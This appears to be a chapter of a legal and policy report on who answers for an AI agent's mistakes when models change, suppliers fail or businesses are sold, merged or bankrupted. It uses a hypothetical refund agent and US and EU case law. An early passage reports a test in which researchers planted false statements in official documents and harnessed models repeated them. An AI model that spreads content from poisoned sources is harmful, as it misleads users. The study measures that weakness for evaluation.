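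The design makes the harness look better than it would in a real deployment. On 43 of the 146 questions, the harness gave the model hints drawn from the benchmark's own labels, such as how to mark an answer when the key called for passing the case to a person. In a real deployment, another system would have to guess those labels. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues recalculated the results for the 103 questions without hints, and the range still shrank, to 18.5 points. They also measured the overlap between the sets of questions that any two models refused, where 1 means identical sets. The overlap rose from 0.19 to 0.33 on the full benchmark but fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.11, on the questions without hints. Two models can therefore refuse about equally often but refuse different people. None of the 103 questions called for a refusal, so this test cannot show whether the models would agree on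 justified refusals without hints.

The harness was also vulnerable to tampering with the official documents. When the researchers planted false statements in them, two models using the harness repeated these as fact in 2 of 12 answers, against 1 of 12 with document search alone. With an added instruction to look for signs of tampering, they repeated none. The numbers are tiny, but the fault is easy to understand, because the harness included an instruction to treat those documents as authoritative.

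The lead author works at Microsoft, which makes two of the ten models. The study also covers less than its title might suggest, because each test was only one question and one answer. The researchers did not test what happens when a vendor replaces a model with a new version, which is the most common event this section covers.

A larger follow-up by Kereopa-Yorke and Praino in August 2026 scored about 12,600 responses from four leading models in South Australia and Victoria. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that the follow-up's harness improved every model, and that the researchers moved it from one state to the other by changing a configuration file. The follow-up's recommendations cover only single answers that give advice, not agents.

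For an agent, the outer layer would have to control actions as well as answers. In the refund example, a short program could block any refund requested more than 30 days after delivery, whatever the model had decided. It could also send earlier requests that the model refused to a member of staff. Blycha and colleagues propose a general version, a component that compares each act with written legal terms and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. They list testing it in practice as an open question. A fixed rule also preserves mistakes. If the retailer's program counted the 30 days from dispatch instead of delivery, it would keep blocking some valid refunds after every change of model.

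### Planned switches

A deployer that chooses to change supplier can keep the old agent running while it tests the new one. For the refund agent, engineers could disconnect the new version from the payment processor and run it more than once on each of several hundred past cases, including late deliveries and requests close to the limit. They would then review every decision that differs from the old agent's. Some differences will be corrections, as the March refusal shows, so somebody who understands the refund policy has to judge them. The responsible officer could then approve the new version and record the date it took over. After that, the retailer should cancel the old supplier's credentials, which would otherwise keep working.

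*Recursive Governance* (2026) is stricter about changes that the provider makes. It would suspend an agent as soon as its provider releases a new model version, discard the record of normal behaviour used to monitor it, and reinstate it only after it passes fresh tests. It allows no exemptions for agents in its first two tiers. Suspending the agent immediately makes sense where a provider replaces the model behind an unchanged name and the deployer finds out afterwards, but it seems excessive where the deployer has fixed the agent to a dated version that will keep working for another six months. The deployer could test the successor during that time without leaving customers unanswered.

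If a company has built many products on a model, removing it can take much longer than testing its successor. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a November report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. The chairs say that American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models is a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. Their estimate is a political warning rather than a measurement, but it fits the evidence that developers rarely leave a provider.

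The companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Open weights also let a deployer keep running a downloaded model after its developer stops supporting it, and rerun a disputed case on the same version a year later. A company that rents a closed model usually cannot do either once the provider retires it.

### When a supplier collapses

Builder.ai, a London company that used AI and human developers to build apps for businesses, entered insolvency proceedings in May 2025, after a lender took about $37 million from its accounts. It had raised roughly $450 million from investors, including Microsoft. It reportedly owed about $85 million to Amazon and $30 million to Microsoft for cloud services. Builder.ai did not run autonomous agents for its customers, so its case applies to agents only by analogy. It does show that a supplier with famous investors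 can still fail, and can owe money to the companies whose computers it runs on when it does.

Suppose a firm like this had built and hosted the refund agent. The cloud account belongs to the supplier, so the host can close it if the supplier doesn't pay, even if the retailer has paid its own bills on time. The engineers who could export the instructions and logs may have lost their jobs that week. The insolvency administrator has to act for all the creditors, so the retailer's request for its files may have to wait. Domain-name registries have emergency operators for such failures, but the retailer would have to rely on whatever it had arranged beforehand.

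If the supplier's servers stay on and the payment login remains valid, the agent might also keep paying and refusing refunds for a while with nobody at the supplier looking after it. The retailer therefore needs its own way to cut the agent off. The simplest is to hold the payment processor account in its own name, so that it can cancel the login without the supplier's help.

### Exit plans, switching rights and escrow

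The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to prepare for the loss of a technology supplier. Under article 28, a firm that relies on a supplier for a critical or important function must have an exit strategy, with documented and tested plans for moving the service and its data elsewhere or bringing them in-house. Under article 30, the contract must provide for the return of data in an accessible format if the supplier becomes insolvent or the contract ends. For critical or important functions, the contract must also provide for a transition period during which the supplier keeps the service going.

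The transition period is useful in an orderly exit, but an insolvent supplier may have no staff left to provide it. An exit plan can also work as intended without solving the accountability problem. A bank could move its agent to a new model without interruption and later find that the agent decides cases differently. DORA also does not cover businesses such as a furniture retailer.

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, goes further by giving customers of cloud and similar services a right to switch. As adopted, it limits the notice a customer must give to two months and the normal transition to 30 days, although a supplier that shows this is technically unfeasible can take up to seven months. The customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data. The right covers data that the customer puts in or generates by using the service, so it would probably cover the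 refund agent's notes and past decisions if the Act applies to the service that holds them. It excludes material protected by the supplier's intellectual property or trade secrets, which normally includes the model. A retailer could therefore leave with a complete record of the agent's decisions but be unable to run the agent.

Under a private escrow agreement, the supplier deposits its source code with a neutral company, which releases it to the customer if an agreed event occurs, such as the supplier going out of business. For an agent, the deposit would also need to contain the instructions, the tool settings, the exact model version and the test cases, because the code alone determines little of what the agent does. Escrow fails if the supplier stops updating the deposit, so the customer should periodically have someone build a working copy from it. Escrow also cannot supply a rented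 model that belongs to a third company, so a retailer with the full deposit might still have to attach a new model, which would result in a new agent.

Logs are easier to protect, because the deployer can copy them to its own storage every day and doesn't have to rely on the supplier when the contract ends. The cloud host's 90-day limit was too short for the March customer, who complained in October. A sensible retention period would therefore be at least as long as customers have to bring a claim, as far as privacy law allows their messages to be kept. Each entry should record the model version and the instructions in force at the time.

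An indemnity can also outlast the contract if the parties specify that it still covers events from before the end date. The retailer could then ask its former supplier to reimburse a refund wrongly refused in March, even if the customer complained after the switch. Many indemnities are capped, and one from an insolvent company may be worth very little. If the retailer has changed models since the refusal, it must also use the logs to show which model made the decision. Teys and Kipriotis warn that ordinary professional indemnity and product liability insurance may not adequately cover AI risks either. The customer can claim against the retailer whether or not a supplier reimburses it.

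## Liability after a merger or asset sale

The retailer remains answerable to its customers when it changes supplier, but a sale of the business can change who is answerable, depending mostly on the legal form of the deal. The US rules grew largely out of disputes about physical products such as ladders and industrial presses. No court appears to have decided whether the buyer of an AI agent must answer for what the agent did before the sale, so applying the rules to agents means reasoning by analogy. The closest ruling decided only whether applicants screened by HiredScore's tools could join the lawsuit against Workday.

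### Share sales and statutory mergers

A share sale does not move any debts. If the retailer had put its online shop into a separate company and sold the shares in June, that company would still owe the March customer $400 after the sale. The new shareholder would not normally owe the money, although the debt would make the shares worth less.

A statutory merger transfers debts. In Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, the Delaware Code's *Status, rights, liabilities, of constituent and surviving or resulting corporations* (2025, section 259) ends the separate existence of every merging company except the survivor. All their debts pass to the survivor, and creditors can enforce them as if the survivor had incurred them. This includes debts that nobody knew about at the time, such as refunds an AI agent had wrongly refused.

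Buyers often limit their exposure to the target's debts by merging it into a subsidiary. The subsidiary then owes the debts, and creditors normally cannot claim the parent company's other property.

### Asset sales and the four exceptions

The seller in an asset sale receives the price, so in principle it can still pay the debts it keeps. The buyer is liable for them only under four exceptions. The Supreme Court of Michigan set out the exceptions in detail in *Turner v. Bituminous Casualty Co* (1976), as did the Supreme Court of California in *Ray v. Alad Corp* (1977). The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, adopted the same four exceptions in section 12 of its restatement on product liability, one of its influential summaries of US law.

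| Exception | Test |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The buyer agreed, expressly or by implication, to take on the debt |
| De facto merger | The business continues with the same management, staff, premises and operations; the buyer pays in its own shares, so the seller's shareholders become its shareholders; the seller soon dissolves; the buyer takes on the debts needed to keep the business running |
| Mere continuation | The buyer is in substance the same company as the seller. California courts require an inadequate price that leaves the seller's creditors short, or at least one person who was an officer, director or shareholder of both companies |
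| Fraud | The parties made the transfer to escape the seller's debts; an inadequate price or a lack of good faith is evidence of this |

Whether a buyer has assumed a liability depends on the wording of the contract. In Turner, the buyer took on the seller's liabilities "as reflected on the balance sheets" on the closing day. The parties disagreed about whether that covered an injury that happened five years later, and the majority did not decide. A promise to take over "the refund agent and all related obligations" could lead to a similar dispute about refunds that no customer had yet complained about.

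A buyer can avoid the de facto merger exception by paying cash, because the seller's shareholders then get no stake in the buyer. It can avoid the mere continuation exception by paying a fair price and having no owners or managers in common with the seller. Keeping the seller's staff and premises does not trigger this exception. Choosing an asset sale to leave the debts behind is not fraud. Justice Coleman, dissenting in Turner, noted that no court had called that choice fraudulent.

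If the furniture retailer sold its shop to an unrelated company for a fair cash price, none of the four exceptions would apply, and the March customer could claim only from the retailer.

### Continuity of enterprise

Charles Turner lost both hands in a power press in 1969. Sheridan, the company that made the press, had sold its business to Harris-Intertype for $6.38 million in 1964 and dissolved days later. A new Harris subsidiary took the Sheridan name and continued the business. Harris argued that because it had paid cash, there had been no de facto merger and it had no connection to the press.

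The Supreme Court of Michigan saw no good reason why an injured worker's claim should depend on whether the buyer paid in cash or shares. It dropped the requirement of shared ownership and kept the rest of the de facto merger test: the business carries on, the seller soon dissolves, and the buyer takes on the debts needed to keep the business running. The court also gave weight to whether the buyer presented itself to the public as the same business. Lawyers call this wider exception continuity of enterprise. The court sent Turner's case back for trial without ordering Harris to pay.

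Michigan later narrowed the rule. In *Foster v. Cone-Blanchard Machine Co* (1999), the Michigan Supreme Court required all three elements and refused to apply the exception where the injured person could still recover from the seller. Under the narrower rule, the March customer could not use the exception while the retailer remained in business and able to pay.

### Product lines

Herbert Ray fell from a ladder in a university laundry in March 1969. The ladder's maker, Alad, had sold its factory, inventory, name and goodwill the previous July for just over $207,000, and had dissolved in August. The buyer also called itself Alad and made the same ladders with the same workers. It did not tell its sales representatives to inform customers of the change.

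The Supreme Court of California accepted that none of the four exceptions applied, but it still allowed Ray to pursue the buyer under strict liability. Under this rule, a manufacturer must pay for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful. The court gave three grounds.

- The sale and the dissolution had virtually destroyed Ray's chance of compensation from the company that made the ladder.
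- The buyer could take over the old company's role of spreading the risk. It had the designs, records and staff to estimate how many old ladders might injure people, and it could insure against those claims or add their cost to the price of new ladders.
- It was fair to make the buyer pay because it profited from Alad's reputation, which the old company could not have enjoyed without also answering for its ladders.

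Under the product line exception, a buyer that continues to make a line of products is liable for defects in the units the seller made. Cupp and Frost explain in *Successor Liability for Defective Products* that, unlike continuity of enterprise, this exception does not require the buyer to have acquired the business as a going concern, but the buyer must keep selling the product line.

### Why most states refuse the wider exceptions

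The New York Court of Appeals rejected the product line exception in *Semenetz v Sherling & Walden, Inc* (2006). A child had lost parts of several fingers in a sawmill in 1999. The following year, the sawmill's manufacturer sold most of its assets for $300,000, and the buyer advertised itself as the same business under a new name.

The judges answered each of the Californian grounds. The victim's loss of a remedy against the old manufacturer does not explain why the buyer should provide one. Small manufacturers struggle to insure even their own products, and competition from larger firms stops them from raising prices to cover old claims. The buyer has already paid for the seller's reputation in the purchase price, so making it compensate the seller's victims would charge it twice.

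The court added that strict liability exists to make manufacturers act more safely, and that it cannot do so if the defendant had no control over the product when it went on sale. It also feared that small businesses would close because nobody would risk buying them. It thought a change with such economic effects should come from the legislature.

The argument about paying twice is the weakest of these. It assumes that the buyer pays full price and then discovers it has inherited claims. Once buyers know the rule, they can offer less, buy insurance, or hold back part of the price until claims come in, as the Michigan court pointed out thirty years earlier. The argument about small firms is harder to answer, because buyers can't adjust their offer for a risk they can't estimate.

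Sources disagree about how widely the states have adopted the wider exceptions. The American Law Institute described them as a small minority position. In 1999 Cupp counted eighteen states that kept to the four traditional exceptions and thirteen, with a larger combined population, that had adopted at least one of the wider ones. That count included New York, before Semenetz. *Product Line Liability Just Doesn't Fly* (Campbell, 2017) lists seven states with the product line exception and five with continuity of enterprise, with one state on both lists, and its state-by-state table adds Alaska to the continuity group. Campbell defends companies in such cases and Cupp favours wider liability, but in both counts most states have neither exception, either because they have rejected them or because they have never had to decide.

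### A buyer's own duty to warn

A buyer that inherits none of the seller's liabilities can still be liable for what it does, or fails to do, after the sale. In *Schumacher v Richards Shear Co*, the New York Court of Appeals considered whether the buyer was liable for the seller's wrongs separately from whether it should have warned people about the seller's machine.

Section 13 of the product liability restatement sets out when a buyer has a duty to warn. The buyer must have agreed to maintain or repair the seller's products, or have a similar relationship with the seller's customers that could bring it economic benefit. A reasonable company in its position must also have given a warning, which depends on four conditions:

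- the buyer knows, or should know, of a substantial risk of harm to people or property;
- it can identify those at risk, and can reasonably assume they do not know about the danger;
- it can reach them with a warning that they can act on;
- the risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them.

In Niccum v. Hydra Tool (1989), Minnesota's highest court found that a company that had bought a manufacturer's business had no duty to warn about a press. The buyer had never serviced the presses, knew of no defect and did not know where the press was. Companies that supply agents by subscription are in a very different position. A company that buys a business whose agents control boilers in apartment blocks, for example, has a list of every customer, earns money from their monthly subscriptions and can send them a warning the same day.

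The warning must also be able to prevent the harm. Yeary (2025), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, discusses claims over a Teva intrauterine device that CooperSurgical took over in November 2017. The claimants had received their devices before then. Florida law governed the cases, and Florida had not adopted section 13. In November 2025 the judge asked for further argument on whether a warning could have made any difference. Yeary argues that no warning could have changed a decision the surgeon had made years earlier. The boiler company could not rely on that argument, because a landlord who receives the warning can still switch the agent off.

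Section 13 would not help the March customer, though, because a wrongly refused refund does not harm a person or property. In a case about rusting cars, a US appeals court rejected a claim for repair costs against the carmaker's successor. The judges reasoned that the defect caused those costs and that a warning would not have stopped the rust, according to Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Limits Successor Liability for Product Defects*.

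### Suing a dissolved company

Section 278 of the Delaware Code, *Continuation of corporation after dissolution for purposes of suit* (2024), keeps a dissolved Delaware company in existence for three years so that it can sue, defend lawsuits and wind up its affairs, though it cannot carry on its old business. The Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware company cases, can extend the period. If somebody sues within the three years, the company continues to exist for that lawsuit until the case is over.

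Sections 280 and 281 require the company to provide for its creditors before it distributes money to shareholders. It can notify them and ask the court to decide how much to set aside for future claims. Otherwise it must make reasonable provision for the claims it knows about and for any that, based on the facts it knows, are likely to emerge within ten years. If the retailer knew about the faulty line in the agent's instructions, it would have to set money aside even for customers who had not complained, but if nobody there had noticed the error, it might lawfully set aside nothing.

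Section 282 limits what a creditor can recover from shareholders. If the company followed one of these procedures, a shareholder with 10% of the shares would owe at most $30,000 of a $300,000 claim. Fox Rothschild's *Potential Limitation of Stockholder Liability* notes that, in any event, shareholders never owe more in total than they received in the dissolution.

The Delaware Court of Chancery has held that it can no longer extend a dissolved company's existence once three years have passed without a pending lawsuit or remaining assets. A claimant can instead ask the court to appoint a receiver to take charge of whatever property is left. In *Anderson v. Krafft Murphy* (2013), the Delaware Supreme Court considered asbestos claims brought more than ten years after a company dissolved. The company had made no provision for future claims, and its only assets were insurance policies with unused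 coverage. The court held that such policies can count as property for a receiver to administer. According to National Law Review, the court also found that the ten-year periods in the statute protect directors and shareholders and do not set a deadline for suing the company.

An insurance policy can still pay after the company that bought it has dissolved. But hardly anyone would ask a court to appoint a receiver over a $400 refund, so customers would probably have to bring their claims as a group.

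### Divisions and economic continuity in the EU

The EU has no general rule on a buyer's liability after an asset sale, so national law applies. In Germany, for example, a buyer that carries on a merchant's business under its old name is liable for the business's debts, unless the parties register a different agreement or tell the creditor about it.

EU law regulates divisions, in which a company splits its property and debts among other companies under a written plan. Directive 2017/1132 normally makes the other recipients liable if the company that received a debt under the plan fails to pay it. If the plan does not allocate a debt, the creditor can pursue any recipient for the full amount. Member states may cap each company's liability at the value of the net assets it received.

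In a 2024 case about the medical technology company LivaNova, the EU's Court of Justice applied the rule on unallocated debts to pollution costs that became clear only after a division. The conduct that caused the costs only had to come before the division. The same reasoning could apply to an agent's mistakes that nobody had noticed when the company split. If the retailer split in two under a plan that did not mention the wrongly refused refunds, the customers could probably claim from either new company.

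Competition law goes further. Several Finnish companies ran an asphalt cartel from 1994 to 2002. Skanska's Finnish subsidiary and two other companies had each bought all the shares in a cartel member, dissolved it and continued its business. The city of Vantaa sued them for the extra it had paid for asphalt. Under Finnish law, generally only the legal person that caused the damage was liable. In 2019 the Court of Justice ruled that the buyers were liable because EU competition law applies to "undertakings", meaning economic units, regardless of which legal persons make them up. The court reasoned that a business could otherwise escape claims by reorganising.

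This principle of economic continuity could matter if a company's pricing agent fixed prices with a competitor's agent, and the company then moved its business to its parent and dissolved. It would not help a customer with an ordinary refund claim.

### Harm before the sale, harm after it, and copies

When an agent causes harm before the sale closes, the seller is liable unless an exception applies. Dating the harm can be difficult because an agent keeps its memory after the sale. Suppose that in May the refund agent wrongly records that a customer has a history of fraud, and in August, under its new owner, it refuses that customer a refund because of the record. The buyer was running the agent when it refused the refund, so the customer should be able to claim from the buyer. The buyer may be able to recover the money from the seller if the sale contract contained a promise about the state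 of the agent's records.

The buyer can be liable for harm after closing without inheriting any liability from the seller. It owes its customers their refunds under its own sales contracts, however careful it was with the agent. Claims for other kinds of harm may require proof of negligence, which depends partly on whether a reasonable buyer would have tested the agent before using it. Testing it on a few past cases with late deliveries would have exposed the error in the 30-day rule. After the first complaints, it would be even harder for the buyer to argue that it could not have known about the error.

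The buyer of an agent also has more control than the buyers in the older cases. The New York judges objected to holding a successor liable when it was "never in a position to eliminate the risk". That objection is fair when the product is a ladder already in someone else's laundry, but the refund agent runs on the buyer's own account, and the buyer can correct its instructions or switch it off.

The seller can also keep a copy of the agent. The retailer might sell the online shop's agent and leave an identical one working for its showrooms. The retailer would answer for the showroom agent's mistakes. But if that copy still used the online shop's name, customers might reasonably believe that it acted for the buyer, and the buyer could be liable if it had encouraged that belief. Someone would then have to prove which of the two agents had dealt with the customer, so each copy needs its own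 name, credentials and logs from the day of the sale.

### Is an agent a product line?

The product line exception fits some agents better than others. The retailer used its refund agent to provide a service and never sold it, and the customer's complaint is about an unpaid refund, not an injury from a defective product. California's courts have kept the exception narrow. In *Monarch Bay II v. Professional Service Industries, Inc* (1999), the owner of an apartment complex damaged by a landslide sued a company that had bought the assets of an engineering firm that approved the site. The California Court of Appeal refused to extend the exception to a negligence claim.

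A company that supplies the same refund agent to hundreds of retailers looks more like the ladder maker. If a buyer takes over that company, keeps its name and continues to sell the agent, all three Californian grounds could apply to copies supplied before the sale. The claimant would still have to persuade the court that software is a product. In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and AI systems (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). Even if an agent counts as a product, the exception helps only people with a strict liability claim.

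Claimants may often not need the exception. Many suppliers run agents on their own servers, so a company that buys such a supplier starts running the existing customers' agents on the day of the sale. If one of those agents causes harm a month later, the claim concerns the buyer's own service. The exception would matter most for harm before the sale, and for copies that customers had downloaded and ran themselves.

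In a few places, continuity of enterprise could cover more than product injuries. Cupp and Frost report that Mississippi's highest court applied it in 2003 to a predecessor's ordinary debts, in a case where the buyer had taken on the predecessor's identity in every other way. A customer's refund claim might succeed in Mississippi but fail in California.

### When the company behind an agent ceases to exist

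After a merger, the old company's agents work for the surviving company. An asset sale transfers only the credentials included in the contract. If the buyer keeps using the team leader's old login, the refund agent may pay the buyer's customers with the retailer's money.

Under the American Law Institute's restatement on agency, a person's authority to act for a company ends when the company ceases to exist. The restatement treats a computer program as its user's tool, not as an agent in the legal sense. Dissolving a company may therefore leave nobody with the right to use a program that can keep running.

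In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) describes an automated newsletter that collects articles, emails subscribers and handles payments. If the record of who owns it disappeared, it could keep running unchanged. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that an agent may also outlive a human owner.

Fagan would give such software a new owner under existing property rules. If it ran on a server that only one person or company used, they would own it. If it ran in a shared cloud, it would belong to the first party to gain decrypted access and take control. Where the software was not worth claiming, the government or charities could offer a reward. These rules would give somebody a reason to take charge of the agent, but Fagan is mainly concerned with untaxed income and idle assets. Earlier victims would gain little unless the new owner also became liable for their claims,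 and then few people would want to take ownership.

### Who pays in the refund example

Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses 750 refunds of $400 each before the June sale, a total of $300,000. After the sale, it wrongly refuses another 375, a total of $150,000, all for furniture bought since the sale. For the share sale and the merger, assume the online shop was already a separate company. The table applies the usual US rules.

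| Form of the deal | Who owes the earlier $300,000 | Who owes the later $150,000 | Most that the buyer's side owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share sale | The shop company, which the buyer now owns | The shop company | $450,000 |
| Statutory merger | The surviving company | The surviving company | $450,000 |
| Asset sale, no exception | The retailer | The buyer | $150,000 |
| Asset sale, an exception applies | The retailer and the buyer, though customers can collect only once | The buyer | $450,000 |
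| Asset sale, no exception, and the retailer then dissolves | The dissolved retailer, from its reserves and insurance; its shareholders, within limits | The buyer | $150,000 |

The customers lose most in the last case. If the retailer had kept back $100,000 and had no insurance, they would recover a third of their money unless they could reach the shareholders. The buyer would owe $150,000 whether or not the retailer had stayed in business.

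The parties can divide the cost differently between themselves. For instance, the retailer might promise to reimburse the buyer for every claim in the first year. After a merger, a customer could still claim against the buyer, and the promise would be worth little once the retailer had dissolved.

### Whether buyers should inherit more claims

Mark Roe, an American law professor, examined the economics of successor liability in a 1984 article in the Virginia Law Review. Both narrow and wide rules can distort decisions. If buyers inherit none of the seller's liabilities, a company facing many future claims can sell its business, distribute the proceeds to its shareholders and dissolve. If buyers inherit all of them, a business may close or stay with poor managers because a better owner will not take on the risk.

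Suppose the online shop would be worth $2 million without the $300,000 in refund claims. If the buyer inherits none of the claims, the retailer's owners can sell for $2 million and dissolve the company, so they lose little by leaving the agent's error uncorrected. If the buyer inherits the claims and knows their size, it will offer only $1.7 million, so the owners bear the cost of the error. Cupp made this argument in 1999, and Alaska's highest court relied on it in 2001 when it adopted continuity of enterprise in a case about a defective rifle.

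The law professor Richard Epstein replied in 2002 that owners could avoid the rule by selling the company in pieces. In the example, a buyer unsure about the claims might deduct $1 million for them and offer only $1 million for the shop. If the stock, the web address and the customer list would sell separately for $1.2 million, the owners would make more by breaking up the business. The shop would close, and the customers would still have no successor to pursue. Marie Reilly, another law professor, shared this concern in 2003, and both doubted that insurers would cover claims that nobody could foresee. Cupp and Frost answer that truly unknowable risks are rare and courts seldom hold companies liable for them, even under strict liability.

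The Michigan judges had replied in Turner that companies continue to merge even though the survivor inherits every debt, and that selling a business in pieces usually brings in less money. The continued popularity of mergers is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies with heavy or uncertain liabilities can choose an asset sale instead.

The case for making buyers inherit liability is somewhat stronger for agents, because a buyer can learn more about an agent's past than about ladders scattered across the country. If the seller has kept the logs, the buyer can test the agent on past cases before signing, which is a reason to make buyers liable for at least the harm that such a test would have revealed. Unlimited liability would still deter a small firm from paying $20,000 for an agent that might carry $300,000 in claims. A cap like the one EU countries may apply after divisions would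 limit that buyer's inherited liability to $20,000 and leave the other $280,000 with the seller, if it still existed.

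## Bankruptcy and licence-and-hire deals

A US bankruptcy court can let a buyer take over a company's business without the old claims against it, even in states that would otherwise hold the buyer liable for them. In a licence-and-hire deal, one company pays to license another's technology and hires its key staff, but does not buy the company. Such a deal can separate a business from its debts without a court.

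Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, has signed two licence-and-hire deals and is now selling its business in bankruptcy. Its chatbots converse but do not act through other software, so the case applies to AI agents only by analogy. It is probably the closest example so far, because the system has kept running while staff, owners and creditors argue over parts of the business.

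### What a free and clear sale does

A company that files under chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code usually keeps running its business under a court's supervision. Its property forms an estate, which it manages for its creditors. Section 363 of the code governs sales from the estate. The company typically finds an opening bidder, called a stalking horse, whose offer sets a minimum price. The court approves rules for the auction, the company notifies its creditors, and other bidders try to beat the offer. The judge then hears objections and decides whether to sign a sale order.

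The order can free the property from anyone else's "interest in such property" on any one of the five grounds listed in section 363(f). For example, the holder may consent, or a court may be able to make the holder accept money instead. The price goes first to lenders with security over the property, and other creditors share what is left after costs. The order often also forbids creditors to sue the buyer as the seller's successor. If the buyer acted in good faith, a later appeal cannot normally undo the sale unless a court put the sale on hold in time.

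Many orders transfer contracts as well. *Order (A) Approving the Sale of the PokerCo Assets*, from an unrelated gaming bankruptcy, combines a free and clear sale with the transfer of contracts and leases to the buyer. For an AI agent, such contracts might cover cloud hosting and the right to use the model.

A mortgage is plainly an interest in property, but a claim for discrimination or injury is less clearly one, because it does not attach to any particular asset. The leading decision for Delaware cases is *Trans World Airlines* (2003), from the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Delaware's bankruptcy judges. American Airlines had bought most of TWA's assets in 2001. Two groups wanted to hold American to TWA's obligations: flight attendants who had won travel vouchers in a sex discrimination settlement, and employees whose discrimination complaints a federal agency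 was pursuing.

The Third Circuit held that both groups had interests in the property, so the sale order could bar their claims against American. It reasoned that the claims arose from the assets because TWA employed these people to run its airline. A court could also convert both kinds of claim into money. Letting them pursue American would have put them ahead of creditors who could claim only from the estate. The bankruptcy judge had also found that the sale was needed to save about 20,000 jobs.

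On that reasoning, a wrongly refused refund would probably count as an interest in the refund agent. Suppose the furniture retailer goes bankrupt and sells its online shop through the court. It owes $300,000 to customers whose refunds the agent wrongly refused and $3.7 million to other creditors, and all rank equally. The shop is worth $2 million without the refund claims.

| | Free and clear sale | Claims follow the shop, and the buyer knows they total $300,000 | Claims follow the shop, and the buyer fears they total $1 million |
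|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $2 million | $1.7 million | $1 million |
| Refund customers receive | $150,000 from the estate | $300,000 from the buyer | $300,000 from the buyer |
| Other creditors receive | $1.85 million | $1.7 million | $1 million |

If the buyer knows the size of the claims, a free and clear sale moves $150,000 from the customers to the other creditors without raising any extra money overall, and everyone recovers 50 cents on the dollar. The sale has a much larger effect when the buyer has to guess their size. In the last column, paying the customers in full costs the other creditors $850,000.

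Equal treatment also depends on no creditor ranking ahead of the others. If a bank had a $2 million mortgage over the shop, it would take the whole sale price and the customers owed refunds would get nothing.

### Claims that a sale order may not bar

General Motors filed for bankruptcy in June 2009. About 40 days later, it sold its main business to a new company mostly owned by the US government. In 2014 the new company began recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch, which could slip out of position while the car was moving, cut the power and disable the airbags. Owners sued, and the new company relied on the 2009 sale order in its defence.

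In 2016 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, ruled that the order could not bar these owners' claims. The old company knew or should have known about the fault before the sale, so it owed the owners direct notice, not just an announcement in the press. Federal law requires carmakers to keep records of their cars' first owners, so the company knew whom to tell. The judges thought the owners might have negotiated better terms if they had received notice, because everyone involved badly wanted the sale to go through.

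A company that runs an AI agent may be able to identify the people it has harmed more easily than a carmaker can. If the retailer knew about the faulty line in the agent's instructions, it could search the logs for refused refunds and email every customer affected. If the retailer didn't do this, a sale order might not bind those customers. But if the host had deleted the logs and nobody had noticed the error, a court might accept a general announcement. Under this rule, companies that keep careful records therefore have more people to notify, although the "should have known" standard offers some protection against deliberate ignorance.

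People injured by a product after a bankruptcy sale raise a harder problem, because nobody can notify them beforehand. Grumman Olson made truck bodies and sold its business in bankruptcy in 2003. Five years later, a FedEx driver crashed in a truck the company had built in 1994, and sued the buyer under New Jersey's product line exception. A federal court in New York held in 2012 that the sale order could not bar the claim, because the driver had had no notice and no chance to object. The driver still had to show that the buyer was liable under the ordinary rules on successor liability.

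Delaware judges do not have to follow these New York rulings, but the right to notice comes from the US Constitution and applies nationwide. In *Grossman's* (2010), a woman had fallen ill long after buying products that allegedly contained asbestos. The Third Circuit held that a claim can exist from the moment of exposure, even if the illness appears after the bankruptcy. Whether the bankruptcy can extinguish that claim depends partly on whether the person had adequate notice.

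The buyer also answers for its own conduct, as it does after any asset sale. The Second Circuit held that General Motors' sale order did not cover claims about the new company's own conduct after the sale. For the refund agent, such claims would include one over the refund it wrongly refused in September.

### How a licence-and-hire deal leaves debts behind

In a typical licence-and-hire deal, the buyer pays for a non-exclusive licence to the technology and offers jobs to the founders and the most valuable engineers. The original company keeps ownership of the technology, along with its name, users, contracts and debts, and appoints new managers if it can.

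The usual exceptions for asset sales fit licence-and-hire deals poorly. The original company has not dissolved, its shareholders usually receive no stake in the buyer, and a large buyer with its own long-established business is hardly the same company under a new name. A creditor can still claim from the company left behind, but the licence fee may have gone to investors, and the people who could explain or repair the company's systems may work elsewhere.

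Microsoft hired two founders of Inflection AI and most of its staff in March 2024, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence. Inflection kept its chatbot, Pi, and found a new chief executive. The UK's competition regulator decided that the hiring and the licence together counted as a merger it could review, but cleared the deal. The decision concerned competition and gave creditors no claim against Microsoft.

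Windsurf is a closer example because it sold an AI coding agent. In July 2025 Google hired its chief executive and some of its researchers and took a non-exclusive licence, reportedly for $2.4 billion. Three days later another AI company, Cognition, agreed to buy the rest of the business, including the product, the brand and the remaining staff. There is no sign that this harmed customers, but one with a question about an old failure might have had to ask both companies, because some of the agent's designers were at Google and its new owner was Cognition.

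Google had made a similar deal with Character.AI in August 2024. The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had left Google to start the company, returned with some of its researchers. Google took a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's technology and reportedly paid about $2.7 billion. Character.AI kept the chatbots and their legal risk.

Several families have sued over teenagers who died by suicide or harmed themselves after using Character.AI's chatbots, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer III died in February 2024, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024. She alleged that Google had helped to create the product. Because her son died before the licensing deal, she did not need to argue that Google had inherited Character.AI's debts. In May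 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her pursue claims that Google had made a component of the product and had aided Character.AI's wrongdoing.

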